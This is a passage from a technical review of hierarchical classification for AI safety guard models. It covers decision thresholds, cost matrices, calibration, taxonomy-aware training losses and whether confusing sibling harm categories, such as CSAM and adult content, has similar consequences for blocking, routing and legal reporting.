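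Cao and colleagues show that their depth penalty raises the threshold from 0.5 to (1 + c)/2. They wanted to require more certainty before a classifier commits to a category, because a threshold of 0.5 requires only that the category be more likely right than wrong. The higher threshold makes it harder for a guard to flag anything. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and only the root passes in the example. The best answer is then "All content", so the guard gives no verdict.

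If a classifier can return several labels, hF rewards hedging with contradictory ones. Answering both Safe and Physical harm has an expected hF of 0.525, higher than any single label in the table, but a filter can't act on that answer. If hF also counts the root, the best answer becomes "Safe and Unsafe".

### When to flag a request

The decision to block a request is simpler if the harm type doesn't matter. Let q be the probability that the request is harmful. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, blocking has an expected cost of 1 − q and allowing has an expected cost of 10q. Blocking is cheaper when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. The general formula is

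threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even when it is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it at 1/11.

The formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.2 implies that a miss is four times as bad. Developers can test a proposed ratio by considering which requests it would block. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should be willing to block a request that has a 10% chance of being harmful, which means blocking nine safe requests for every harmful one at that level of risk. If that seems excessive to them, the ratio they proposed is too high.

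The full matrix moves the threshold slightly because it also penalizes naming the wrong type or no type. The threshold is 1/11 if the classifier is certain of the type and rises to 1/10 if the best available label is Unsafe. Once the classifier flags a request, the best label under the matrix is the deepest category with more than half of the total probability of harm. Physical harm has 0.35 of the 0.55, or 64%, and Violence has only 36%, so the label is Physical harm. Many teams would probably want a rule like this, with a low threshold for blocking and a higher one for naming the harm.

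Mekala and Gupta (2018), in *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss*, extend the threshold formula to the whole tree. They give each step between a parent and child two costs, one for wrongly going down to the child and one for wrongly stopping at the parent. The child's threshold is the cost of wrongly going down divided by the sum of both costs. Their proof requires thresholds of at least 0.5 just below the root and higher ones further down, so that no two siblings can pass at once and the classifier can follow a single path. A guard that flags at 1/11 breaks this condition. A request with a 20% chance of being harmful would pass the threshold for Unsafe and could also pass the one for Safe. The developer then has to compare the expected costs directly.

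### Matching the decision rule to the score

Plaud and colleagues give a faster way to find the best label for a broad family of costs. They call a cost "hierarchically reasonable" if it meets two conditions:

- if the true leaf is under a category, predicting that category costs less than predicting its parent;
- if the true leaf is not under the category, predicting it costs more than predicting its parent.

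For a Violence item, answering Physical harm must therefore cost less than answering Unsafe, and answering Weapons must cost more than answering Physical harm. The matrix above breaks the second condition for safe items because every harmful label costs 1. Plaud and colleagues also allow a version in which labels that share only the root with the true leaf cost the same. The matrix fits that version if answering with the root costs as much as a false alarm on safe items and as much as a miss on harmful ones.

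The algorithm first adds up the leaf probabilities to get a probability for every category. It then uses the costs to compute two probability limits for each category. If the category's probability is below the first limit, the category can't be the best answer. If it is above the second, the category's parent can't be the best answer. Finally, the algorithm compares the expected costs of the few categories that remain. When the cost is path length, both limits are 0.5, which gives the earlier shortcut.

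Comparing every label is easy with eight labels but can be slow in a large tree. In Plaud and colleagues' tests, a full comparison took 126 milliseconds per image with 843 categories and 290 milliseconds with 1,190. For one of their scores, the algorithm cut this to about 2 milliseconds in both cases. Opir's harm taxonomy falls between these sizes, with 996 categories, so the difference could matter for a guard that has to respond before a chatbot does.

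They tested the method on two image datasets, one with 608 leaf categories of everyday objects and animals and one with 1,010 leaf categories of plant and animal species. Using probabilities from a range of existing and newly fine-tuned models, they compared the best rule for each score with common alternatives, such as choosing the most likely leaf. The best rule improved results over the average of the alternatives by 1% to 5% for most scores and by about 10% for path length.

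The gains are modest because most images are easy. If a model is nearly certain that a picture shows a piano, every sensible rule produces "piano". When Plaud and colleagues blurred the images, the rules produced different labels more often and the gains grew. In one example, the likeliest-leaf rule kept predicting specific breeds, which were wrong, while the rule for hF moved from "golden retriever" to the broader "hunting dog", which was still correct. Ambiguous requests may have a similar effect on a guard, but the study included no text and no safety classifiers.

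The rule that is best in theory didn't always perform best in practice. With the image model ConvNeXt Tiny, it gave an average path length of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for choosing the most likely leaf. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a real model's probabilities are only estimates.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Expected costs are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. A threshold of 1/11 makes sense if about one in eleven requests with a score of 1/11 is harmful. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way.

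Even a calibrated classifier can become unreliable when the share of harmful content changes. Elkan derives a correction, which is easiest to write with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new traffic / odds of harm in the training data)

Suppose half the training data was harmful and the classifier gives a request a 0.55 probability of harm. If only 5% of real traffic is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.06. This is below the blocking threshold of 1/11, so the best decision changes from blocking to allowing. The correction assumes that harmful requests are rarer in real traffic but otherwise look the same as in the training data, which may not hold if users deliberately try to evade the classifier.

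A classifier's expected cost can match its actual average cost even when its probabilities are wrong. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove that errors at different points in a tree can cancel out. In the uncertain request above, the classifier puts Physical harm at 0.35 and Sexual abuse at 0.20, so answering Physical harm has an expected cost of 0.925. Suppose that among many such requests, 55% are really safe, 30% are Physical harm and 15% are Sexual abuse. The actual average cost is then also 0.925, because the classifier has made two errors that offset each other. It has overstated the chance of harm by 10 percentage points and understated the share of harmful requests that are Physical harm.

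Futami and colleagues therefore measure the error at each branching point before summing the errors, and propose a method that corrects only the branches that need it. This matters to a team that may later change its costs, because errors that cancel under one cost matrix may not cancel under another.

### Comparing guards without a default threshold

A threshold of 0.5 on every category can make a good guard look bad, although it is a natural default and the right choice for path length. If a guard gives every harmful item a score between 0.3 and 0.45 and every safe item a score below 0.2, its recall is zero at a threshold of 0.5, but it classifies every item correctly at 0.25. A comparison at 0.5 would measure the scale of the guard's scores rather than its ability to recognize harm.

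Spreading the probability over several harms causes the same problem. In the uncertain request, no single harm scores above 0.20, so a guard that compares the highest category score with 0.5 would allow the request. Adding the four probabilities gives 0.55, which is enough to flag it. This works because each item has exactly one leaf, but it would overcount if an item could have several.

The decision rule can even reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are close. In Plaud and colleagues' results for two image models, ConvNeXt Tiny has a shorter average path length than Swin V2 Tiny when both choose the likeliest leaf (0.81 compared with 0.84). When both use the rule designed for path length, Swin V2 Tiny has the shorter average (0.81 compared with 0.83).

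The area under the hierarchical precision-recall curve, which Plaud and colleagues reported in their earlier work on text, doesn't depend on any one threshold. A guard whose scores are all too low gets the same area as one that ranks items the same way but has better-scaled scores, so the area is a fairer test of how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones.

The area covers thresholds that no operator would use, so a guard can have a larger area than another and still be worse at the threshold in use. The area also treats the different errors as hF does, and it requires scores, which some guards don't provide.

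For a guard with a known use, it is better to agree on the costs first. The evaluator can then choose each guard's threshold to minimize average cost on a separate set of examples, and compare the guards on the test set. Elkan recommends a similar step for classifiers that rank items well but give badly scaled probabilities. If nobody can agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100 and check whether the same guard scores best each time.

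## Does training on a taxonomic loss reduce serious mistakes?

A decision rule changes the label a classifier gives but not the underlying probabilities. Training on a taxonomic loss is meant to improve those probabilities by penalizing the model more when it favors labels far from the right one in the tree. In experiments on image and topic classification, the average mistake was often milder after this training, but largely because the models made more mild mistakes. There is little evidence on whether it reduces missed harm.

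### How the tree enters training

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions on the training examples are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct leaf. If the correct leaf is Violence and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the other 0.8 all goes to Weapons, all goes to Safe, or is split among several leaves.

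Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, proposed two ways to change that. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a leaf into a chain of choices. For Violence, these are the probability of Unsafe, then of Physical harm given Unsafe, then of Violence given Physical harm. Each choice has its own weight:

loss = − sum over the nodes from the top level to the true leaf of e^(−α × depth) × ln P(node given its parent)

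Unsafe is at depth 1, Physical harm at depth 2 and Violence at depth 3. If α is 0, every weight is 1 and the formula gives ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α gives choices near the root more weight relative to those near the leaves, so the loss rewards a model for putting probability on the right broad class, even when that probability is spread over several leaves.

Their other method, soft labels, changes the training target. In ordinary training, the target for a Violence item is 100% Violence. Soft labels give some of that probability to other leaves, and each leaf's share shrinks exponentially with the height of its lowest common ancestor with Violence, at a rate set by a parameter β. With β = 5, the target for a Violence item in the worked example is 79% Violence, 15% Weapons, about 3% for each leaf under Sexual abuse and 0.5% Safe.

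With a conditional softmax, the model assigns probabilities to the children of each node separately, then multiplies the probabilities along the path to a leaf. The loss is still the cross-entropy of the leaf, so it doesn't penalize serious errors more than mild ones. Any reduction in serious errors has to come from learning a separate prediction at each node.

*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) introduced hierarchy-aware cross-entropy (HACE). The model gives a probability to every node, and each node's total includes the probabilities of all nodes below it. HACE also spreads the target up the path from the true leaf to the root. With the "dilution" setting at 0.5, the target for a Violence item is 50% on Violence, 25% on Physical harm and 12.5% each on Unsafe and the root. Both changes are necessary because without targets above the leaves, the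 totals there don't affect the loss, and without totals, a category competes with its parent for probability.

The table shows the loss for a Violence item when the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to Violence and 0.8 to one other leaf. Losses are comparable only within a column.

| Leaf that gets the other 0.8 | Cross-entropy, including conditional softmax | Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | HACE, dilution 0.5 |
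|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Adult sexual content | 1.61 | 0.59 | 1.21 |
| Safe | 1.61 | 0.98 | 1.41 |

Both tree-based losses penalize leaning toward Safe the most, but, as with ancestor height, only because the tree has an Unsafe node. Hierarchical cross-entropy also gives the lowest weight to choices between siblings, including the choice between Adult sexual content and Child sexual abuse. Shieldstral's developers instead trained their guard specifically to tell siblings apart.

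### Milder mistakes, but more of them

Bertinetto and colleagues tested their losses with ResNet-18, a small image network, on the same two image datasets used to test decision rules in the previous section. They measured a mistake's severity by the height of the lowest common ancestor.

| Dataset | Training loss | Images mislabelled | Severity per mistake | Severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
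| Objects and animals | Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Objects and animals | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Objects and animals | Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Species | Cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Species | Hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Species | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Species | Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |

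At the stronger settings, the average mistake became less severe, but the models made so many more mistakes that the total severity rose. The weaker settings did better. On species images, they reduced the total severity by about 4% without mislabelling more images.

Even that small gain may not be reliable. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments without first shrinking the images, which improved every model's results. On species, the average severity over all images was then 0.960 for ordinary cross-entropy, slightly better than the 0.976 for soft labels with β = 30. Cross-entropy was also more accurate, at 59.6% compared with 58.2%.

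### The mistake-severity trap

Average severity per mistake is a misleading measure because adding mild mistakes lowers it. Suppose a guard misses 10 harmful items and makes no other errors. If severity is measured by path length, each miss scores 4, so the average is 4.0. A second guard misses the same 10 items and also puts 30 other items in a sibling of the correct category, which scores 2 each. Its average is (40 + 60) / 40, or 2.5. The second guard scores much better on this measure even though it makes all of the first guard's mistakes and 30 more.

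Karthik and colleagues prove that additional mistakes lower the average severity per mistake whenever they are milder than the existing average. When they counted mistakes at each level of severity, the models trained with strong taxonomic-loss settings made about as many severe mistakes as models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and many more mild ones, which lowered their average. Conversely, a developer who fixes only confusions between sibling categories will see severity per mistake rise.

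Averaging the penalty over all items, with correct labels counted as 0, fixes this. On the 1,000 items of the worked example, the first guard averages 0.04 and the second 0.10, which ranks them correctly.

*Hier-COS* (2025) points out that this average mostly tracks accuracy and doesn't capture severity well. Bertinetto and colleagues found that it rose almost linearly with the error rate across their models. The organizers of the ImageNet image-recognition competition had stopped using a similar score years earlier because it ranked entries in the same order as ordinary error did.

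In a guard's average loss, a drop in one kind of error can also offset a rise in another. If a new version of the second guard fixed all 30 sibling confusions but missed 20 harmful items instead of 10, its average loss would fall from 0.10 to 0.08, and only the separate error counts would show the increase in missed harm.

### Leaving the model alone

Karthik and colleagues argue for keeping ordinary training and changing only the decision rule, so that the classifier picks the leaf with the lowest expected cost. The new rule reduced average severity only marginally. They prove that when cost is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the rule never changes a label that the model gives a probability above 0.5, and modern networks usually give their top label a higher probability than that. The rule improved the ranking of the runner-up labels much more. That could help a moderator who chooses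 from several suggested harm types, but not a filter that acts on one label.

The 0.5 limit comes from penalizing errors in both directions equally. With a higher penalty for misses, as in the previous section's matrix, the decision rule can prevent many more missed harms than the image results suggest, but it also produces more false alarms.

Such a rule depends on good probabilities, and training on the tree can make them worse. Karthik and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On objects and animals, it was 1.6% for ordinary cross-entropy and 59% for soft labels with β = 5. A high error is expected here, since soft labels train the model to be unsure even when the answer is clear. Rescaling the model's confidence afterwards reduced the error to 11%. Hierarchical cross-entropy had a much lower error of 4% at α = 0.5, or 2.6%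 after rescaling.

### Text classification

Safety classifiers mostly process text, and the results on text are mixed. Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017), in *Hierarchical loss for classification*, gave a model credit for the probability it put on each node along the true path, halving the credit at each level down. They compared simple text classifiers trained on the logarithm of this credit with ones trained on ordinary cross-entropy, and also trained classifiers on the broadest classes alone.

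| Texts | Broad class correct: ordinary / hierarchical / broad classes only | Leaf correct: ordinary / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| News, 200,000 training articles | 88% / 87% / 88% | 80% / 53% |
| News, one article per leaf | 21% / 26% / 32% | 5% / 6% |
| Questions and answers | 80% / 80% / 80% | 72% / 71% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99% / 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% |
| Articles on fish, one per leaf | 38% / 60% / 60% | 7% / 1% |
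| Wikipedia extracts, one per leaf | 61% / 66% / 69% | 23% / 1% |

The hierarchical loss helped with broad classes only when the model trained on a single example of each leaf, and in two of those three cases it left the model almost unable to identify the leaf. Training on the broad classes alone did at least as well on them every time. A developer who cares most about the safe-or-unsafe verdict should probably train an output for that verdict directly. Wu and colleagues suspected that their training method was partly responsible for the weak results, because it adjusted the parameters of related leaves independently. They recommended using their measure mainly to evaluate classifiers.

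Plaud and colleagues used BERT, a much stronger language model, in their text experiments. The simplest method treated every category as a separate yes-or-no question, without using the hierarchy. It had the highest area under the hierarchical precision-recall curve on news (93.7%) and book descriptions (90.3%), and came within 0.1 points of the highest on scientific abstracts. CHAMP, a loss that penalizes wrong labels more the further they are from the correct ones, scored slightly lower on all three, as did HiTIN, a more elaborate model that encodes the hierarchy.

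The tree did help on a set of Wikipedia articles with 1,186 categories, up to six levels deep. The conditional softmax scored 90.9%, compared with 90.7% for HiTIN, 89.9% for CHAMP and 89.2% for the yes-or-no method. It helped most with the deeper categories. When Plaud and colleagues cut the tree to two levels, the conditional softmax lost its lead and scored within 0.1 points of HiTIN and the yes-or-no method. Most harm taxonomies have two or three levels, so results for guards are more likely to resemble those from the two-level tree.

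### Newer losses

Chan and colleagues trained six kinds of image model on three datasets, and HACE had higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The average gain was 4.7 percentage points, but a good part of it came from one model whose accuracy on bird species rose from 30% to 51%. The median gain was 2.6 points. HACE also had more chances to score well, because each figure is the best of six runs for HACE and the best of four for cross-entropy.

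Some of the gain may not come from the tree. Ordinary label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to all the leaves equally, beat plain HACE for three of the six models on the bird dataset. HACE combined with label smoothing was the best method for four of the six, so the tree may still help.

Chan and colleagues report accuracy, which shows that HACE made fewer mistakes but not whether the remaining ones were milder. Their closest test of severity uses aircraft, where each model variant belongs to a family. HACE matched or beat cross-entropy on 59 of 70 families. But the same network's accuracy on exact variants was also 10.7 percentage points higher, and every correct variant is also a correct family, so the family result may reflect fewer mistakes rather than milder ones.

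Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, offer better evidence because they compared the mistakes of models with about the same accuracy. Their method puts a small classifier at each branching point of the tree, and each classifier also estimates how much evidence it has for its choice. When the method mislabelled an aircraft, it still named the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so its mistakes were less severe.

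Their other dataset, of skin lesions, is closer to the safety problem. Liu and Zhuang point out that confusing two kinds of mole is a very different error from calling a melanoma benign. The version of their method that did best at the middle levels raised class-averaged accuracy one level below the top from 55.5% to 59.7%. At the top level it scored 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for ordinary cross-entropy. Other versions scored up to 88.6%, but the differences were within the noise. Errors at the top level, which has only four classes, accounted for 70% to 74% of all wrong leaf predictions. In a guard's tree the top-level choice is between Safe and Unsafe, so an improvement confined to the middle levels would not reduce missed harm.

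A plain conditional softmax didn't help either, with a leaf accuracy of 32.0% on the lesions compared with 32.9% for ordinary training.

Liu and Zhuang's approach has a different advantage that could matter more for guards. Many safety datasets don't label harm types, but a model that learns one choice at a time can still use their items to train the top-level choice and skip the lower ones. When Liu and Zhuang removed the detailed diagnosis from three quarters of their training images, top-level accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. It fell by 3.7 points for an ordinary classifier that spread the missing detail evenly over the possible leaves, and by 3.8 points for one that discarded those images. The classifier that discarded them was slightly more accurate on the leaves, however, at 52.0% compared with 51.2%.

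### What carries over to harmful content

Tests on harmful content are scarce. *HierSentNet* (2024) includes one on tweets labeled for whether they are offensive, whether they have a target, and whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. Splitting the task into those successive decisions raised macro-F1 on the first decision from 72.8% to 74.2%. It didn't change the score over all five final labels, or the F1 for tweets aimed at a group, the type closest to hate speech. The classifiers were simple, and their training didn't penalize distant errors more than near ones. The gain could also have come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer missed offensive tweets, since macro-F1 counts both.

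In the SemEval-2024 competition on persuasion in memes, one team got its best results by combining a hierarchical loss with predicting ancestor categories. But the competition scored systems by hF, so we can infer little from the result about how many memes the system missed altogether.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns 29 fine-grained categories, grouped into 9 dimensions, with ordinary multi-class classifiers. Training updates only an added module and leaves the underlying model frozen. The closest experiment to this setup is by Chan and colleagues, who trained only a final layer on top of a frozen image model. HACE raised accuracy there by 5.1 percentage points on aircraft, 1.5 on birds and 0.3 on everyday objects.

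*ProGuard* (2025), a guard model for text and images, learns from a reward for each answer. It gets 1 point for a correct verdict on the user's request and 1 point for a correct verdict on the assistant's reply. For harmful items, it can get another half point for correctly judging whether the harm fits the taxonomy at all, and half a point for naming the exact category. The reward doesn't measure distance in the tree, so a sibling of the correct category gets no more credit than a category from another branch. But it does give more weight to detecting harm than to categorizing it, because missing a harmful request loses at least a full point, while naming the wrong category loses only half a point.

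A developer can also penalize particular confusions directly. *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way* (2017) tested losses of this kind on images in 100 classes and found that they reduced errors between broad groups without lowering overall accuracy. For a guard, such a loss could add an extra penalty when harmful content is labelled Safe, or when child sexual abuse is labelled as adult content, wherever those categories are in the tree.

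How well the image results carry over depends partly on whether the tree reflects similarities that a model can detect. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in the tree, their losses became much worse at keeping mistakes close to the correct class in the new tree. Harm taxonomies come from policies and laws, so requests in sibling categories can share little wording. For example, a kidnapping plan may read more like a travel question than a description of a fistfight. Hierarchical losses may therefore work less well on harm types than on species, whose classification follows visible features more closely.

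The 20,000 posts that Kirk and colleagues labelled at three levels would allow a direct test. Researchers could train the same model with and without a taxonomic loss, set both versions to the same false-alarm rate, and count how many sexist posts each version labels "not sexist".

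## Do sibling categories have similar consequences?

Every score that gives partial credit for a nearby label assumes that confusing nearby categories does less damage than confusing distant ones. The tree contains no information about damage, so the assumption needs an argument. It would go roughly like this:

1. People who design taxonomies put similar harms next to each other.
2. Similar harms call for similar responses.
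3. If two harms call for the same response, confusing them changes little.
4. Confusing siblings should therefore cost less than confusing distant categories.

The third step is fairly safe, but the first two often fail. How much that matters depends on how the operator uses the label.

### How categories become siblings

Designers may group harms by subject, wording, victim or the law they break. The evaluation tree in *Shieldstral* puts child sexual abuse material (CSAM) under Sexual Abuse but Child Abuse under Health Harm. The table shows how this placement affects hierarchical F1 (hF) for one item, with an Unsafe node added above the broad classes.

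| Label given to an item of CSAM | Relation in the tree | hF |
|---|---|---|
| Child Grooming | Sibling | 0.75 |
| Pornography | Same broad class, different parent | 0.50 |
| Child Abuse | Different broad class | 0.25 |

A child safety team would probably rather have the item mislabelled as Child Abuse than as Pornography, because the first label could still get it to someone who deals with crimes against children, while the second might not.

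The same developers drew a second tree for generating training data. It has a single broad class for crime, with 13 leaves that cover drugs, fraud and hacking, among others. The evaluation tree splits this class into Property Crime, Cybercrime and Drug Crimes. Labelling a hacking request as a drug request therefore has an hF of 0.25 in the evaluation tree and at least 0.50 in the training tree. The developers made the trees different on purpose, to check that the guard had not just memorized its training categories.

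Their testing method also shaped the evaluation tree. Each test compares a harm with its sibling, so every subcategory needed at least two leaves. Terrorism shares a parent with Espionage, under Political Harm. Wang and colleagues instead group Terrorism with Insult and with Horror and Gore, under Toxic. Their guard predicts only the broader category, so an operator who sees "Toxic" can't tell whether it flagged terrorism or an insult.

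Some categories are defined by what the others leave out. In the first Llama Guard taxonomy, Criminal Planning covers crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft, but only if no other category fits, so its members need not have much in common beyond being illegal. It is also the largest category, accounting for 58% of the harmful prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled (3,915 of 6,769).

Weapons show how far designers can disagree. Suppose a classifier mistakes a request about nerve gas for one about rifles.

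- In *Shieldstral*, this is a sibling confusion, because Conventional Weapons and weapons of mass destruction share a parent.
- In *HaloGuard 1.0*, it crosses branches. Chemical weapons are in a cluster with biological and nuclear ones, while firearms are in another with illegal drugs, property crime and regulated professional advice.
- In Llama Guard's first taxonomy, it isn't an error at all, because one category covers both guns and chemical weapons.

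*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) arranges more than 66 harms by who or what suffers them. As a result, fraud against businesses and fraud against individuals are on opposite sides of the tree.

All of these arrangements can be reasonable for their purposes. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, uses its clusters only to organize the policy and track its coverage. Problems arise when someone derives a table of penalties from such an arrangement.

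### When siblings call for different responses

US law treats the two sexual-content leaves of the worked example very differently. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online service provider with actual knowledge of apparent CSAM must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that makes the report available to law enforcement. Providers have no such duty for lawful adult content. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and raised the fines. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users now faces up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones.

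A wrong label does not in itself break this law. Providers have no duty to search for the material, and the reporting section doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag alone amounts to actual knowledge. The practical danger is that nobody reviews mislabelled material. If an operator sends items labelled "Child sexual abuse" to a trained reviewer but automatically blocks those labelled "Adult sexual content", child sexual abuse material with the second label is blocked without anyone learning that there is something to report.

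The opposite mistake can hurt someone too. If an operator filed reports directly from its classifier's labels, mislabeled legal adult content could lead the police to investigate someone who had done nothing illegal, since a report may include the user's email and IP addresses.

The required response can differ within a category. A provider must report an apparent CSAM offense, but may choose whether to report one that seems only planned or imminent. A classifier could assign the correct leaf in both cases, and the operator still wouldn't know whether it had to report.

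Self-harm raises a similar problem. When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues' Llama Guard policy treats any reply that doesn't link to health resources as inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. If a classifier labelled the user's message Violence, an application that handles violent content with a plain refusal would fail this user. Missing the message altogether might do less damage if the chatbot would then offer a helpline.

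Putting self-harm far from violence in the tree would raise the penalty for confusing the two, but it would not separate people who promote suicide from people who are considering it. The training tree in *Shieldstral* has separate leaves for Suicide & Self-Harm and Need Suicide Support, both in its health domain. Judging by the names, the first is for content to block and the second is for people to help. A score based on that tree would treat confusing them as a fairly mild error.

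### What the operator uses the label for

Sibling categories are more likely to have similar consequences when less depends on the label. If an application gives the same refusal to every harmful request, confusing two harm types changes nothing for the user. If one team reviews all sexual content, a sibling confusion in that branch may need only a quick correction.

The table applies this to the worked example, one use of the label at a time. Classifier A labels 20 harmful items Safe, B swaps siblings, and C swaps leaves across branches.

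| Use of the label | What counts as an error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Harmful item gets through | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Routing, one team per broad class | Item doesn't reach the right team | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Routing, plus a separate child safety team | Item doesn't reach the right team | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal reporting | Child sexual abuse not sent for legal review | 5 | 5 | 5 |
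| Legal reporting | Other content sent for legal review | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| User notices | Explanation missing or wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Trend statistics | Total error in the counts of the four harms | 20 | 0 | 0 |

B does better than C only in routing. For the other uses, the distance between the true and predicted leaves does not affect the counts.

In legal reporting, the sibling confusion may be worse. B and C both send five wrong items to the reviewer, but B's are adult sexual content and C's are requests about weapons. A reviewer can dismiss a question about guns at a glance, but may have to work out how old the person in a sexual image is.

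Counting all wrong notices equally hides large differences in how serious they are. Telling someone who asked about guns that the request was violent is a small mistake. B also tells five people who asked for adult content that they asked for child sexual abuse, and C tells five people who asked about weapons the same thing. Both groups would have good reason to be upset, but scoring by the tree penalizes C's mistake more, mainly because weapons and sex are different subjects.

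Trend statistics are accurate for B and C because their errors cancel. B labels five Violence items as Weapons and five Weapons items as Violence, so both totals stay at 50. Real errors may not cancel. If B mislabelled five items of child sexual abuse as adult content and made no errors in the other direction, the operator would count 45 cases of child sexual abuse instead of 50. A later rise in the count could then reflect a better classifier rather than more abuse.

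### Grouping harms by response

One remedy is to redraw the tree so that siblings really do call for the same response. For an operator that blocks all four harms but also sends child sexual abuse for legal review, it might look like this:

```
Unsafe
├── Block
│   ├── Violence
│   ├── Weapons
│   └── Adult sexual content
└── Block and send for legal review
    └── Child sexual abuse
```

Confusing child sexual abuse with adult content now has an hF of 0.33 instead of 0.67, while labelling violence as adult content rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Averaged over all 1,000 items, B and C tie at 0.990, compared with 0.993 and 0.987 in the original tree. The tie makes sense for this operator because 10 of each classifier's 20 errors trigger the wrong response, and the other 10 only give the item the wrong name.

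The drawback is that the response tree fits only one operator. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves the response to each application. A chatbot for schools and one for fiction writers would probably handle adult content differently, so they would need different trees, and their scores would not be comparable. An operator can at least use the response tree only for scoring and keep its usual taxonomy for everything else.

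A response tree also keeps the symmetry of hF, so labelling child sexual abuse as adult content still costs the same as the reverse.

### Severity tiers

Another option is to rank harms by how serious they are. *HaloGuard 1.0* assigns each harm policy to one of four risk tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Room for legitimate discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | CSAM; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Narrow |
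| High | Violence, offensive hacking, firearms | Meaningful |
| Moderate | Drugs, fraud | Broad |
| Sensitive | Self-harm support, hate speech | Depends on context, with a high risk of false alarms |

These tiers don't match the clusters. Firearms and drugs are in the same cluster but have different tiers, and CSAM has the same tier as nerve gas despite being in a different cluster. *Shieldstral* also assigns tiers separately from the branches of its evaluation tree, rating 12 leaves critical, 26 high and 14 medium.

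The penalty for confusing two harms shouldn't depend on how many tiers apart they are. CSAM and chemical weapons are in the same tier, so labelling CSAM as a chemical weapons request would carry no penalty, even though the item would go to the wrong specialists. The Sensitive tier also doesn't belong on a scale of severity, since it marks the policies where context matters most and false alarms are likely. The developers use the tiers mainly to decide how much harmless content to generate around each harm, and the guard does not output tiers.

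Tiers work better for missed harms than for confusions between harms. A miss involves only one harm, so its penalty can depend on that harm's tier. An operator might set the penalty at 20 for a critical item and 5 for a moderate one. When a classifier mistakes one harm for another, the operator can't work out the consequences just from how serious each harm is.

Wang and colleagues assign requests and responses to five levels based on the verdicts of three guard models, so the levels don't measure severity. One guard has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, and the researchers sorted the 12 possible combinations into the five levels. The highest level requires all three guards to classify the content as unsafe. An obvious insult can therefore rank above a disguised request for bomb-making instructions that one guard fails to flag as unsafe.

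The levels correspond somewhat to perceived risk. Annotators compared 1,000 pairs of items from different levels and judged which was riskier. They agreed with the ranking on 71% of the pairs, called 18% a tie and reversed the other 11%. But they were judging the risk of the content, not the consequences of mislabeling it.

### A short list of critical pairs

An operator can also use the tree's penalties by default and override them by hand for the few confusions that matter most. Candidates include confusions between child sexual abuse and adult content, between self-harm and violence, and between ordinary firearms and weapons of mass destruction.

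The 52 leaves in *Shieldstral*'s evaluation tree form 1,326 pairs, but only 94 are within the same broad class, and 26 of those are siblings. The tree is most likely to set penalties too low for these 94 pairs. A small team could read them all and decide which need a higher penalty, and for which direction of error.

However, changing the costs for a single pair of categories can distort the comparison. In the cost matrix from the earlier section, a sibling confusion cost 1 and a cross-branch confusion cost 2, which gave B a total of 20 and C a total of 40. If the operator raises the cost of labelling child sexual abuse as adult content to 8, and the cost of the reverse to 3, B's total rises to 65 while C's stays at 40. C now looks better, although it also keeps five items of child sexual abuse from the reviewer because it labels them Weapons, which isn't on the list.

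Basing the penalty on the consequence of the error fixes this. Keeping child sexual abuse out of legal review by labeling it as another harm would carry a penalty of 8, and sending any other harmful content there by mistake would carry a penalty of 3. The totals are then 65 for B and 75 for C. A's total remains 200, because the penalty for every missed harm is 10. The difference between B and C now comes entirely from the milder errors, which keep their original penalties.

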